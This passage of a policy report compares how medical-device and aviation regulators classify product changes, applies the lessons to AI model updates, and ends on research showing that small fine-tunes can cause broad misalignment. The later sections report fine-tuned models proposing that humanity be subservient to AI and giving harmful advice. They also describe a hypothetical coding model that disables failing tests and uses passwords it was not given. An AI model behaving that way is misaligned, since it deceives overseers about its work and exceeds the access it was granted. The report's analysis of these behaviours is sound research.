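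| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, including later training | A "substantially modified" version, by criteria that large developers publish | Transparency report by the time of release | Compute for who is caught, neither compute nor a described effect for the change |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, though a state office can adopt rules | As in California | As in California |
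| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Transparency report, plus yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | As in California |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 2027) | Developers of tools that influence important decisions, and some modifiers | A material change of use, or an update likely to affect outputs or performance | Notice to customers; a modifier may also take on documentation duties | A described effect |

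## How do medical device regulators classify changes?

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must apply to the regulator again before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the device's intended use changes in a major way. The maker can also ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without applying again. Both rules are more specific than the state AI laws that leave "substantially modified" undefined, but they depend on the device having a defined medical use and measurable performance.

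### The American test

Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. Devices without a suitable predicate can take a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

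The rule on changes to cleared devices is in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3). The maker needs a new 510(k) for either of two kinds of change:

- one that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example a change in design, material or manufacturing process
- a major change in the intended use

The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where a change that affects safety or effectiveness normally requires a further application even if the effect isn't significant.

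The FDA and manufacturers have sometimes disagreed about what "major" and "significant" mean. The agency published guidance on the subject in 1997 and a companion for software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). This guidance isn't binding, but it explains the test much more fully than the EU has so far explained "substantial modification".

A maker that rewrites its software to improve patients' results significantly will probably have to apply, just as it would if the change might make results worse. The AI Act's word "affected" also raises the question of whether improvements count. The FDA has decided that they do for medical devices, presumably because a maker can be wrong about having improved something.

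Because the rule uses the word "could", a maker whose own assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety must apply even if the changed device then passes every routine test. If the maker decides that it doesn't need to apply and a test then produces an unexpected result, it must reconsider that decision.

### Four questions about a software change

The FDA sets out a series of questions for the maker to work through:

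1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the maker probably doesn't need to apply.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, the maker probably doesn't need to apply.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably has to apply.
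4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions, or performance specifications directly connected with the intended use? If so, the maker probably has to apply.

Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. The maker judges how severe the harm would be before taking safeguards into account. The maker often can't estimate how likely a software failure is, because software tends to fail systematically, whenever certain conditions arise, and traditional statistics don't describe that well. If it can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it has to judge the risk by severity alone.

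The FDA's hypothetical examples include several pairs of similar changes with different results.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A surgical robot's software allows its instrument to move further after a component fails | New 510(k) | The change loosens a safeguard against serious injury, even though the maker's analysis finds the new limit safe |
| The same robot calculates movement more accurately and keeps the old limit | No new 510(k) under question 3; the maker goes on to question 4 | The safeguard still meets its specification |
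| A laboratory analyser works 20% faster because samples react for less time | New 510(k) | Shorter reactions could make the results less useful for diagnosis |
| A laboratory analyser works 5% faster because samples reach the test area sooner | Normally a record in the maker's files | The test itself is unaffected |
| An intensive-care monitor gets a better algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms | New 510(k) | Detection is what the device is for |

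None of the four questions concerns how much work a change takes. Replacing the company logo on every screen might mean editing many software modules but would probably not require an application, whereas changing one number in the robot's software would.

The size of a change still matters as a warning sign. The FDA says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly. It also considers unintended effects more likely in software without clear boundaries between its parts. AI regulators could similarly use training compute as a reason to examine a change more closely, but not as the test of whether the model is new.

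### Adding up small changes

Each time the maker changes a device, it must compare the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), not just with the previous version. If the FDA has not cleared any changes since the device was first legally marketed, the maker must compare the changed device with that original version.

Suppose the FDA clears an intensive-care monitor that detects 97% of dangerous heart rhythms. Six updates follow, each lowering that figure by half a percentage point. No single update looks important, but after the sixth the monitor detects only 94%, and the maker must decide whether the three-point loss is significant. It may already have had to apply for a new clearance after the fourth or fifth update. When one release combines several changes, the maker has to judge them both separately and together.

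The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models contain no such rule, so three firms could each add a quarter to a model's training compute without any of them becoming its provider. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggested a periodic check on accumulated changes. The FDA's method is simpler and probably better, because the maker checks every change against a baseline that doesn't move between changes. If the Lyon firm had to compare every version of its CV sorter with the one it first assessed, it would notice a five-point fall in the share of women on the shortlist even if the fall had taken five years.

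The baseline moves when the FDA clears a new version. If the agency cleared the monitor at 94%, the maker would compare later updates with that figure. A device could therefore change a great deal over a series of clearances, although the FDA would have reviewed each version.

Between clearances, the maker decides whether a change requires an application. It must record that decision, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. Under the EU's one-third criterion, by contrast, a company that concludes it isn't a provider has no clear duty to keep its calculation. Device makers must also review and validate design changes that don't need an application, even those they call patches or bug fixes. ISO 13485, an international standard whose requirements the FDA considers substantially similar, was due to replace most of these quality rules in February 2026.

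### Approving changes in advance

The ordinary test works badly for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. Nearly every useful retraining of the heart monitor could significantly affect how well it detects dangerous rhythms, and would therefore need a new 510(k). The maker might then leave a mediocre algorithm in use for years.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a solution called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker doesn't need a further application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, notification if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes.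 Section 515C applies to all devices, not only those with AI.

The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025. It followed a version from December 2024, which officials explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need an application. A plan has three parts:

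- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also specifies whether software or a person will put the change into effect, and whether all devices will get the same version.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance and the update procedure, and sets the criteria a new version has to meet.
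- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all of them together. It compares the modified versions with the original device and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

The FDA recommends a table that connects each planned change with the parts of the protocol that apply to it. For the intensive-care monitor, an invented plan with one change might look like this:

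| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the detector on new recordings from the same type of sensor, to reduce false alarms |
| Data | Recordings from eight hospitals, three of which supply only test data |
| Retraining | The architecture stays the same and only the parameters change |
| Evaluation | At least 95% of dangerous rhythms detected, and at least 10% fewer false alarms than the original device |
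| Update | An engineer approves the release, and every hospital receives the new performance figures |
| Main risk and response | The detector might miss more dangerous rhythms in older patients, so the 95% minimum also applies to patients over 75 |

The protocol has to be precise because a percentage by itself doesn't settle much. If the retrained monitor detects 384 of 400 dangerous rhythms in a test, its score is 96%, but the true rate could be lower. An approximate 95% margin of error is:

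1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of dangerous rhythms in the test. With 400 dangerous rhythms, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 94.1%, which is below the minimum. With 2,000, the margin falls to 0.9 points, and the maker could say with reasonable confidence that the monitor detects more than 95% of them. If the plan didn't fix the size of the test, the maker could use a small sample, on which a weaker version might pass by chance.

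The FDA also expects test data that were not used in training, that represent the intended patients, and that generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Otherwise, a monitor could perform well in testing just because it had adapted to one hospital's equipment.

### Carrying out a plan

The FDA's own example is a hypothetical imaging system that analyses pictures in real time and highlights possible cancers. The maker supplies it together with an imaging drug. The FDA authorises the system with a plan that allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels. (Sensitivity is the share of real lesions that the system finds, and specificity the share of healthy tissue that it correctly leaves alone.)

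The maker retrains the system as the protocol requires. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its performance is statistically equivalent to the original's. The plan covered both the change and the method, so the maker can release the new version and only has to document it. Later, the maker wants to sell a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the maker has to apply to the regulator.

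Suppose instead that the first retraining had made the system faster but lowered its sensitivity below the fixed level. The change would then have failed the protocol, and the maker would have had to apply the ordinary test, which in most such cases leads to a new application. The maker couldn't simply relax the criterion, because changes to an authorised plan generally need FDA review too.

The FDA gives three kinds of change that can suit a plan for AI:

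- better measured performance after retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type of signal
- new sources of the same type of input, or a limited extension to new types
- use for a particular group within the original patient population, once the maker has retrained the model on more data from that group

All of these changes keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. If the FDA finds the plan inadequate, the maker can withdraw it and get clearance for the device alone.

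Plans can cover devices that keep learning automatically after sale. The FDA acknowledges that automatic changes are more complicated and suggests that the maker set boundaries for them. For instance, a hospital's monitor might adjust its own alarm threshold within a tested range, and its software would reject any value outside that range. Testing the whole range in advance is difficult, especially if different hospitals' monitors learn different things.

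These requirements are much stricter than the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance, which lets a provider that assesses its own system decide how specific to be. An FDA reviewer would presumably reject a plan to replace a heart monitor's model "whenever a better one appears", because the plan describes no specific change and sets no criterion.

Section 515C also requires another company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not a version later changed under the plan. Otherwise, if the plan allowed a small loss of accuracy, a competitor could match the less accurate version and then lose more accuracy under its own plan, and the standard could fall further with each new product.

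Hospitals need to know which version of a device they have. The FDA recommends that the labelling say the device has an authorised plan. After each change, the maker should update the labelling to describe the device's current performance, the data and how it made the change. The public summary of the FDA's decision should outline the planned changes and the performance the changed device must reach, which would let outsiders check at least whether the maker had committed to anything measurable.

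The FDA's examples explain the rules but are invented, so they don't show how well makers apply those rules. If a maker wrongly decides that an update doesn't need FDA review, the mistake may go unnoticed until patients are harmed or an inspector reads the maker's files. Predetermined change control plans reduce that risk for the changes they cover because the FDA sees the criteria beforehand, but the maker still runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed.

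### The European counterpart

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, has published guidance called MDCG 2020-3 on significant changes. According to CERRE, the guidance combines a decision flowchart with examples of software changes that are and aren't significant. It is one of the models for the lists that CERRE wants the AI Office to publish.

MDCG 2020-3 has a narrower purpose than the FDA's software guidance. It covers devices certified under the EU's older directives, which can stay on sale during a transition to the current Medical Device Regulation as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. The most similar rule in AI law is therefore the one for high-risk systems that were on the market before the AI Act's duties apply. Those systems lose their protection after a significant design change, which the 2026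 Regulation doesn't define. The Commission could therefore start from the device guidance, and CERRE's suggestion makes even more sense for this rule than for substantial modification in general.

Some medical AI will come under both EU device law and the AI Act. Software that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. An update could then be acceptable under one law but need a new assessment under the other. For instance, retraining might leave a monitor's overall accuracy unchanged but alter its accuracy for different groups of patients, which CERRE says could affect compliance with the AI Act. The maker could use one set of tests for both laws if it designed them from the start to measure each group separately.

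Even a well-made plan can miss problems when devices depend on each other. In CERRE's hospital example, the planned update to the risk score disrupted the ward monitor. The FDA asks makers to consider how a planned change affects the rest of the same device, including its hardware and other software functions, but that wouldn't necessarily reveal a problem in another company's monitor.

Other countries are also adopting change plans, a trend that Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) calls "burgeoning". In 2023 the American, British and Canadian regulators published five shared principles for these plans. There is no common approach yet, though one would help makers that sell the same retrained device in several countries. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, has drafted a *Technical Framework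 for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which describes how to manage AI in devices from development onwards. The draft states that it doesn't interpret any country's law or imply that the rules are converging.

### Could the same rules work for general-purpose models?

Device regulators can ask whether a change affects safety or effectiveness because they know what the device is supposed to do. A heart monitor has a defined group of patients, a limited range of inputs and a correct answer for most recordings. A general-purpose model may be used to write contracts, comfort teenagers and repair databases. Anyone judging whether a change made it more effective must first choose a task, and no test set can represent its users as well as recordings from several hospitals represent intensive care patients.

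AI developers would also find it hard to answer "no" to the FDA's third question. A developer that retrains a large model can rarely rule out a new risk of serious harm, and when it couldn't estimate the probability of a harm, it would have to judge by severity alone. If "could" meant the same for AI models as it does for devices, almost every update might need an application. If developers had to apply only when they had found a specific new danger, the rule would not cover dangers they hadn't looked for.

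Neural networks also lack the clear boundaries between parts that make ordinary software easier to change safely. An engineer who edits a device's printing module can often show that the alarm module is unaffected. But fine-tuning can alter parameters that a model uses for many tasks, so training it on contracts might change how it responds to a teenager. The FDA's reasoning about loosely structured code implies that this makes unintended effects more likely.

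According to a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, nobody can yet give bounds in advance on how a model will behave after fine-tuning. This is a serious objection to copying the impact assessment, in which a device maker explains beforehand why the planned changes will leave the product as safe as the original. A developer of a general-purpose model could write such an explanation but would have little to base it on.

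The objection is weaker against the modification protocol. The maker of the heart monitor only has to commit to testing the next version and holding it back if it misses the criterion, which it can do without knowing how that version will perform. The company with the programming model could likewise commit to running every new version on the same 2,000 software projects and holding back any version that, in more than 1% of them, disabled failing tests or used passwords it hadn't been given. That would have stopped the version that did so in 6% of projects, however little compute the extra training had taken.

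Such a plan would cover only the behaviour that the company had thought to measure. A version could pass all 2,000 projects and still have become more willing to deceive users about something else. A heart monitor's defined use limits how many things can go wrong in this way, and a regulator can check most of them before sale. A plan for a general-purpose model would be most useful for dangers the developer already knows how to test for, and it couldn't justify skipping a wider assessment after a major round of training. The FDA's comparison with the last cleared version would be easier to adopt, because it doesn't depend on a defined medical use. The developer would only need to keep a version that someone has properly assessed and run the same tests on it and the modified version.

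## How do aviation regulators classify changes?

Aviation regulators classify a change to an approved aircraft by how much of the earlier safety work still applies. Most changes leave the original approval in place. After a significant change, the affected parts of the aircraft must meet current safety standards, and a very extensive change requires a new approval for the whole design. Regulators classified Boeing's 737 MAX as a significant change, but it still reached airlines with a flight-control function that contributed to two fatal crashes.

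### From minor changes to a new certificate

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one after the maker has shown that the design meets the applicable safety standards. Regulators keep updating those standards to improve safety, so a company that amends an old certificate may face easier requirements than a competitor with a new design.

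The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, contains most of the American rules in *Changes to Type Certificates*. Section 21.93 classifies changes as minor or major, and section 21.101 determines which standards a changed aircraft must meet. Section 21.19, in the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, covers the most extensive changes. Sections 21.19 and 21.101 make up the changed product rule.

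| Class | Test | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | Use an approval method that the FAA accepts, which may allow approval before the maker submits any data |
| Major but not significant | Any other change that the FAA finds not to be significant | Show that the change and the areas it affects comply, if necessary with older standards |
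| Significant | The general configuration or principles of construction are not retained, or the assumptions used for certification no longer hold | Show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards in force on the date of application, apart from some exceptions |
| Substantial | The change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" | Apply for a new type certificate and show that the whole aircraft meets current standards |

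Regulators apply separate tests for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. A change that may make an airliner louder is normally an "acoustical change" as well as a minor or major one, so a modification that is trivial for airworthiness can still need a noise assessment.

The European Union's rules, also called Part 21, have almost the same structure as the American ones and similar numbering. Point 21.A.91 separates minor from major changes, 21.A.101 determines the applicable standards, and 21.A.19 covers changes that need a new certificate. An FAA presentation describes the American guidance as harmonised with the approach of the EU, Canada and Brazil. Harmonisation matters to aircraft makers because they usually need approval in all of these places.

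### What makes a change significant?

In a 1997 proposal, the FAA described a growing trend towards amending old certificates. Each new model might differ little from the one before, but after several amendments the latest could differ substantially from the original. The FAA's final rule of June 2000, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, therefore applied the latest standards to significant changes as far as practicable. A 2012 amendment with the same title clarified that the maker has to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects.

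A change is automatically significant if it meets any of the three criteria in section 21.101. One is a change to the aircraft's general configuration, or basic layout, such as replacing piston engines with turboprops. Another is a change to its principles of construction, which are the materials and manufacturing methods. Building the entire wing from composites instead of metal would count, but using a composite for one bracket would not.

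The assumptions used for certification are harder to define. The FAA's current guidance describes them as the evaluations and decisions that led to the approval of the original aircraft. They include its flight limits, its role, the methods the maker used to show compliance and, where necessary, pilot training. Pressurising an unpressurised cabin or adapting a land-based aeroplane to operate from water invalidates some of them.

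This criterion has caused disagreement. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written by an advisory committee drawn mainly from industry, finds the current definition difficult to apply consistently. The committee also reports a perception that regulators use the criterion as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. It proposes treating assumptions as invalid only when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the original methods of showing compliance no longer work.

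That definition would be more predictable, but it could miss important errors in a maker's assumptions. Suppose a maker assumes that pilots will respond to a fault within three seconds, and a new system makes ten seconds more realistic. If the maker reused its old simulator method with the three-second figure, the method would still work but the assumption would be false.

### Why thrust and weight are not enough

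Section 21.19 mentions power, thrust and weight. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the advisory committee rejected requiring a new certificate whenever one of these grew by a fixed percentage. A percentage is convenient, but it doesn't measure how much of the safety work the maker has to repeat.

None of the changes in the committee's examples counted as substantial, though their size varied widely. The thrust of the Piper J-3 Cub, a light aircraft, rose by 188% under one certificate. One modification gave the Grumman AA-5A 73% more power without any other change to the airframe. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle airliners by about 30%, while those of the Cessna 560XL business jet rose by as much as 87%. The committee concluded that no single limit would work even for aircraft of the same category, because it could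 be low enough to penalise harmless upgrades or high enough to let a maker avoid a new certificate for a design that needed one.

For airliners, the committee instead proposes that a change should be substantial if it affects at least three of five characteristics:

- the main physical configuration or overall construction, such as the position of the wing
- the size or structure of the airframe, for instance a fuselage more than 40% longer or a wing area more than 30% larger
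- the systems, if accumulated changes extensively affect the aircraft's overall architecture or critical parts of how the crew interacts with it
- the principle of propulsion
- thrust or maximum take-off weight, if either changes by more than 45%

The historical evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that manufacturers did not repeat most of the safety work after these changes, not that they were right to skip it. Congress had told the FAA to re-examine the practice that produced those decisions, and the manufacturers on the committee would benefit from keeping it. The argument against a single number is still persuasive, because a more powerful engine in an otherwise unchanged aircraft plainly affects fewer things than a new wing, cockpit and fuselage. Training compute is a similarly convenient number for AI models.

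### How earlier changes add up

When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all previous relevant design changes. Its advisory circular explaining this rule, *AC 21.101-1B* (2022), has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes.

In an example from the FAA's committee, a maker adds a row of seats to an airliner, which raises its maximum take-off weight by 9%. It later updates the cockpit displays, then raises the weight by another 10%. The structural standards have not changed since the original model, so the FAA would compare the latest version with that model and consider a 19% increase. According to the committee, 10% has historically been the threshold between significant and non-significant changes. The combined increase exceeds that threshold, although neither increase does on its own.

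The comparison point can differ between parts of the aircraft. If the maker had brought the structure up to the latest standards when it added the seats, later weight increases would be compared with that version, while the cockpit displays could still be compared with an older one. Using separate comparison points is more precise than using one for the whole aircraft, and the maker gets credit for safety work it has already done.

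The comparison point for substantial changes is in dispute. In practice, manufacturers have compared each new model with the one they were modifying. An international group of regulators argues that section 21.19 was originally meant to require comparison with what it calls the reference type design, which is either the first certified design or a later one whose manufacturer had shown that the entire aircraft complied.

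The difference could be very large for an old family of aircraft. Many current models might already be near or past the point of needing a new certificate. The committee generally opposes a separate reference design and wants exemptions if the FAA adopts one, including a five-year transition. It also wants to let makers of aircraft already over the limit increase characteristics such as weight, thrust and wing area by up to another 10%. This allowance would protect past investment but exempt some of the designs that have changed most.

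### When older standards can remain

Even after a significant change, the maker doesn't have to bring everything up to the latest standards. Areas that the change doesn't affect can keep their old standards. So can affected areas if the FAA finds that the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. The maker normally can't use standards older than those in the existing certificate.

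The FAA sometimes attaches design conditions to an exception, such as keeping a feature that makes the aircraft safer than the old standard required. The FAA's committee notes that if a later change or repair weakens that feature, the exception no longer has a basis. This ties the exception to the reason for granting it, so nobody has to argue about whether the later change was large.

An application to change an airliner lasts five years. If the maker needs longer, it must choose a later application date and may have to meet newer standards. The FAA sets special conditions for novel design features that the existing standards don't adequately cover.

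For light aircraft up to 6,000 pounds, the maker can normally rely on the standards in the original certificate. The FAA can still require compliance with newer ones in an area where it considers the change significant.

### The 737 MAX

The type certificate for the Boeing 737 dates from 1967. Fifty years later, the FAA approved the first version of the 737 MAX by amending that certificate. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier models, which changed how the aircraft handled at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

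Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the movement to about 2.5 degrees each time it activated. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the airflow.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise and counter it within a few seconds. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the simulator tests behind this assumption had left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157. On both flights, pilots faced several warnings at once while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According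 to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*, the MAX was out of service for 20 months.

The FAA treated the MAX as a significant change rather than letting it pass as a minor one, so Boeing already had to show that the changed and affected areas complied with current standards, apart from the exceptions. The classification didn't determine how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, how many sensors it used or what Boeing assumed about pilots, so Boeing could have made the same errors in a completely new aircraft.

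But the classification did affect what got a fresh examination. Because the MAX was an amendment, the FAA could let Boeing keep older standards for parts of the design, including parts of the cockpit alerting system, although a newer standard had stricter provisions on false warnings. A modern alerting system might have made the fault easier to understand, but it would not necessarily have saved either aircraft.

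The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended that regulators examine every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew. This criticism applies directly to the changed product rule, because a maker can assess each altered part correctly and still overlook how the parts work together.

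Pilot training was a separate decision from whether the MAX needed a new type certificate. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A new type certificate would not by itself have required Boeing to describe MCAS to pilots.

The MAX also shows that the timing of regulators' checks on assumptions matters. The early version of MCAS could do much less than the final one, so a judgement of the early version's danger was weak evidence about the aircraft that airlines received. Boeing would have had to reconsider its assumptions about pilots each time it made MCAS more powerful.

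### What has changed since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 required the FAA to reform how it approves amended designs. The agency had to evaluate changes from a whole-aircraft perspective, define key terms, and develop objective criteria for significant and substantial changes. It also had to decide how far certain features, such as a new or revised flight-control system, should rule out an amended certificate.

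The Act also required an international team, according to the FAA's *Notice of Availability of Recommendations*. That team's report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations*, is dated September 2022. The FAA set up the advisory committee in April 2024, received 14 recommendations that December and asked for more detail in July 2025. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) gave the committee until 15 July 2026, and it submitted its further recommendations a week early.

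Nearly six years after the Act, manufacturers still work under essentially the rule that applied to the MAX. Aviation Week's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, but the agency missed that target. In August 2026, the eCFR still contained the three old criteria for a significant change, and the latest amendment to section 21.101, from February 2024, was part of new rules on fuel efficiency. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists several proposed rules from July to mid-September 2026, but none on changed products.

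A January 2024 FAA proposal, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, would require makers of new and modified airliners to submit certain safety information and keep disclosing it afterwards. Under the 2020 Act, this information includes details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. In a separate document, the FAA confirms that a change with an appreciable effect on the characteristics concerned must be classified as major. These measures address how MCAS grew during development more directly than a new definition of "substantial" would.

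In 2024, regulators in the EU proposed adding some of the international team's recommendations to point 21.A.101, according to a document in the register of Transpordiamet, Estonia's transport authority.

A simpler reform would stop makers from amending a certificate after a certain number of years. That would have prevented Boeing from using a certificate from 1967, but Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reports that a study by the research organisation Mitre found "no clear safety benefit" in such a limit. A certificate's age is a poor guide to which assumptions have failed. Mitre saw more promise in applying newer rules to safety-critical areas of a modified design.

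### Tracing what a change affects

For AI alignment, checking whether old assumptions still hold is a better test than measuring effort. For example, the programming model disabled failing tests much more often after further training. If its developer had justified the release by assuming that the model would almost never do this, that assumption would now be false, however much compute the extra training had taken. A regulator could ask for a new assessment for that reason alone.

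It would be harder to decide how much of the old assessment the developer could keep. Aircraft engineers have to trace the effects of a change through the rest of the design. The FAA's committee proposes that they sort every component, function and characteristic into four categories, and uses a new wing as an example:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The maker deliberately changes it | The new wing |
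| Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions around it change | The part of the fuselage that holds the wing |
| Undetermined | Nobody yet knows whether its conditions have changed | The fuselage well in front of or behind the wing |
| Unaffected | Its conditions are the same as before | The rear fuselage, if measurements show the same loads |

Engineers could settle the undetermined cases by modeling the loads or by flying the aircraft with strain gauges attached to the fuselage. If the loads differ from those on the old version, the affected area extends further along the fuselage, and the engineers keep checking until they find no difference. If they can't establish whether an area is affected, they have to treat it as affected. Old test data may be enough to show that an affected area is safe, but the area still counts as affected.

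Some safety requirements concern the whole aircraft, which widens the boundary. Replacing one cockpit display might physically affect only the screen, its bracket and its wiring. But a failed display could mislead the pilots about another system, so the maker has to consider that system too. Boeing's assessment of MCAS missed this kind of connection.

Engineers can calculate how loads pass through a fuselage, so if a strain gauge shows no change at one point, they can infer something about the structure beyond it. Developers of AI models have no equivalent tool. They can compare a retrained model with the old one on thousands of tasks, but the result on one task may be a poor guide to the result on another. A retrained model could answer medical questions exactly as before and still have become less honest about its own mistakes.

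If AI developers followed the committee's rule for undetermined areas, they would have to treat nearly all of a model's behaviour as affected by nearly every round of training. That would be reasonable after a major round, but impractical for a model that changes every week.

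## Does training compute track changes in alignment?

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model's alignment has changed. Researchers have made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the EU's one-third criterion allows. Equally short training on different data changed almost nothing. Few experiments have tested very large rounds of further training, so it's hard to tell how often a compute threshold would flag a model whose behaviour had stayed the same.

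An alignment-relevant change is a change in what a model tends to do or pursue that makes an earlier safety assessment of it unreliable. A regulator that used compute as a sign of such changes could be right or wrong in two ways each:

| | Alignment-relevant change | No such change |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute above the threshold** | Correct alarm: the invented programming model that disabled failing tests more often after training with 40% of its original compute | False alarm: a large round of training that leaves the model's tendencies as they were |
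| **Compute below the threshold** | Miss: a model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after a short fine-tune on insecure code | Correctly ignored: a short fine-tune on harmless data |

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known cases of training compute failing to track a change in alignment come from research by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. According to the publisher's press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model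 proposed that humanity should be subservient to AI, and some of its other answers contained harmful or violent advice.

Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's English summary, they also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists later experiments that produced it with incorrect advice on many subjects, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even data about aesthetic preferences.

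The effect doesn't require a large change to the parameters either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, leaving its roughly 14 billion original parameters unchanged and training only adapters. An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. For a layer with a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of parameters, or 25 million, a rank-1 adapter has only 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000. The model became misaligned both with a single rank-1 adapter and with larger, rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

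To measure this, Rao and colleagues asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each at regular points during training, and had another model score the answers. A standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests showed no strong sign of emergent misalignment, because the problem mostly consists of harmful answers to harmless questions. A developer that reran only its refusal tests after the fine-tune could have concluded that nothing important had changed.

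### The same amount of training, different results

The clearest evidence that training compute doesn't track changes in alignment comes from experiments that keep the amount of training constant and change something else. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets that earlier researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment, with one pass through the data and the same settings each time. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and toxic content, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

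For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved deceptively in 60% of cases before the fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. A shift of zero means no change, and a shift of one means that the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, the results were:

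| Model | Parameters | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 |
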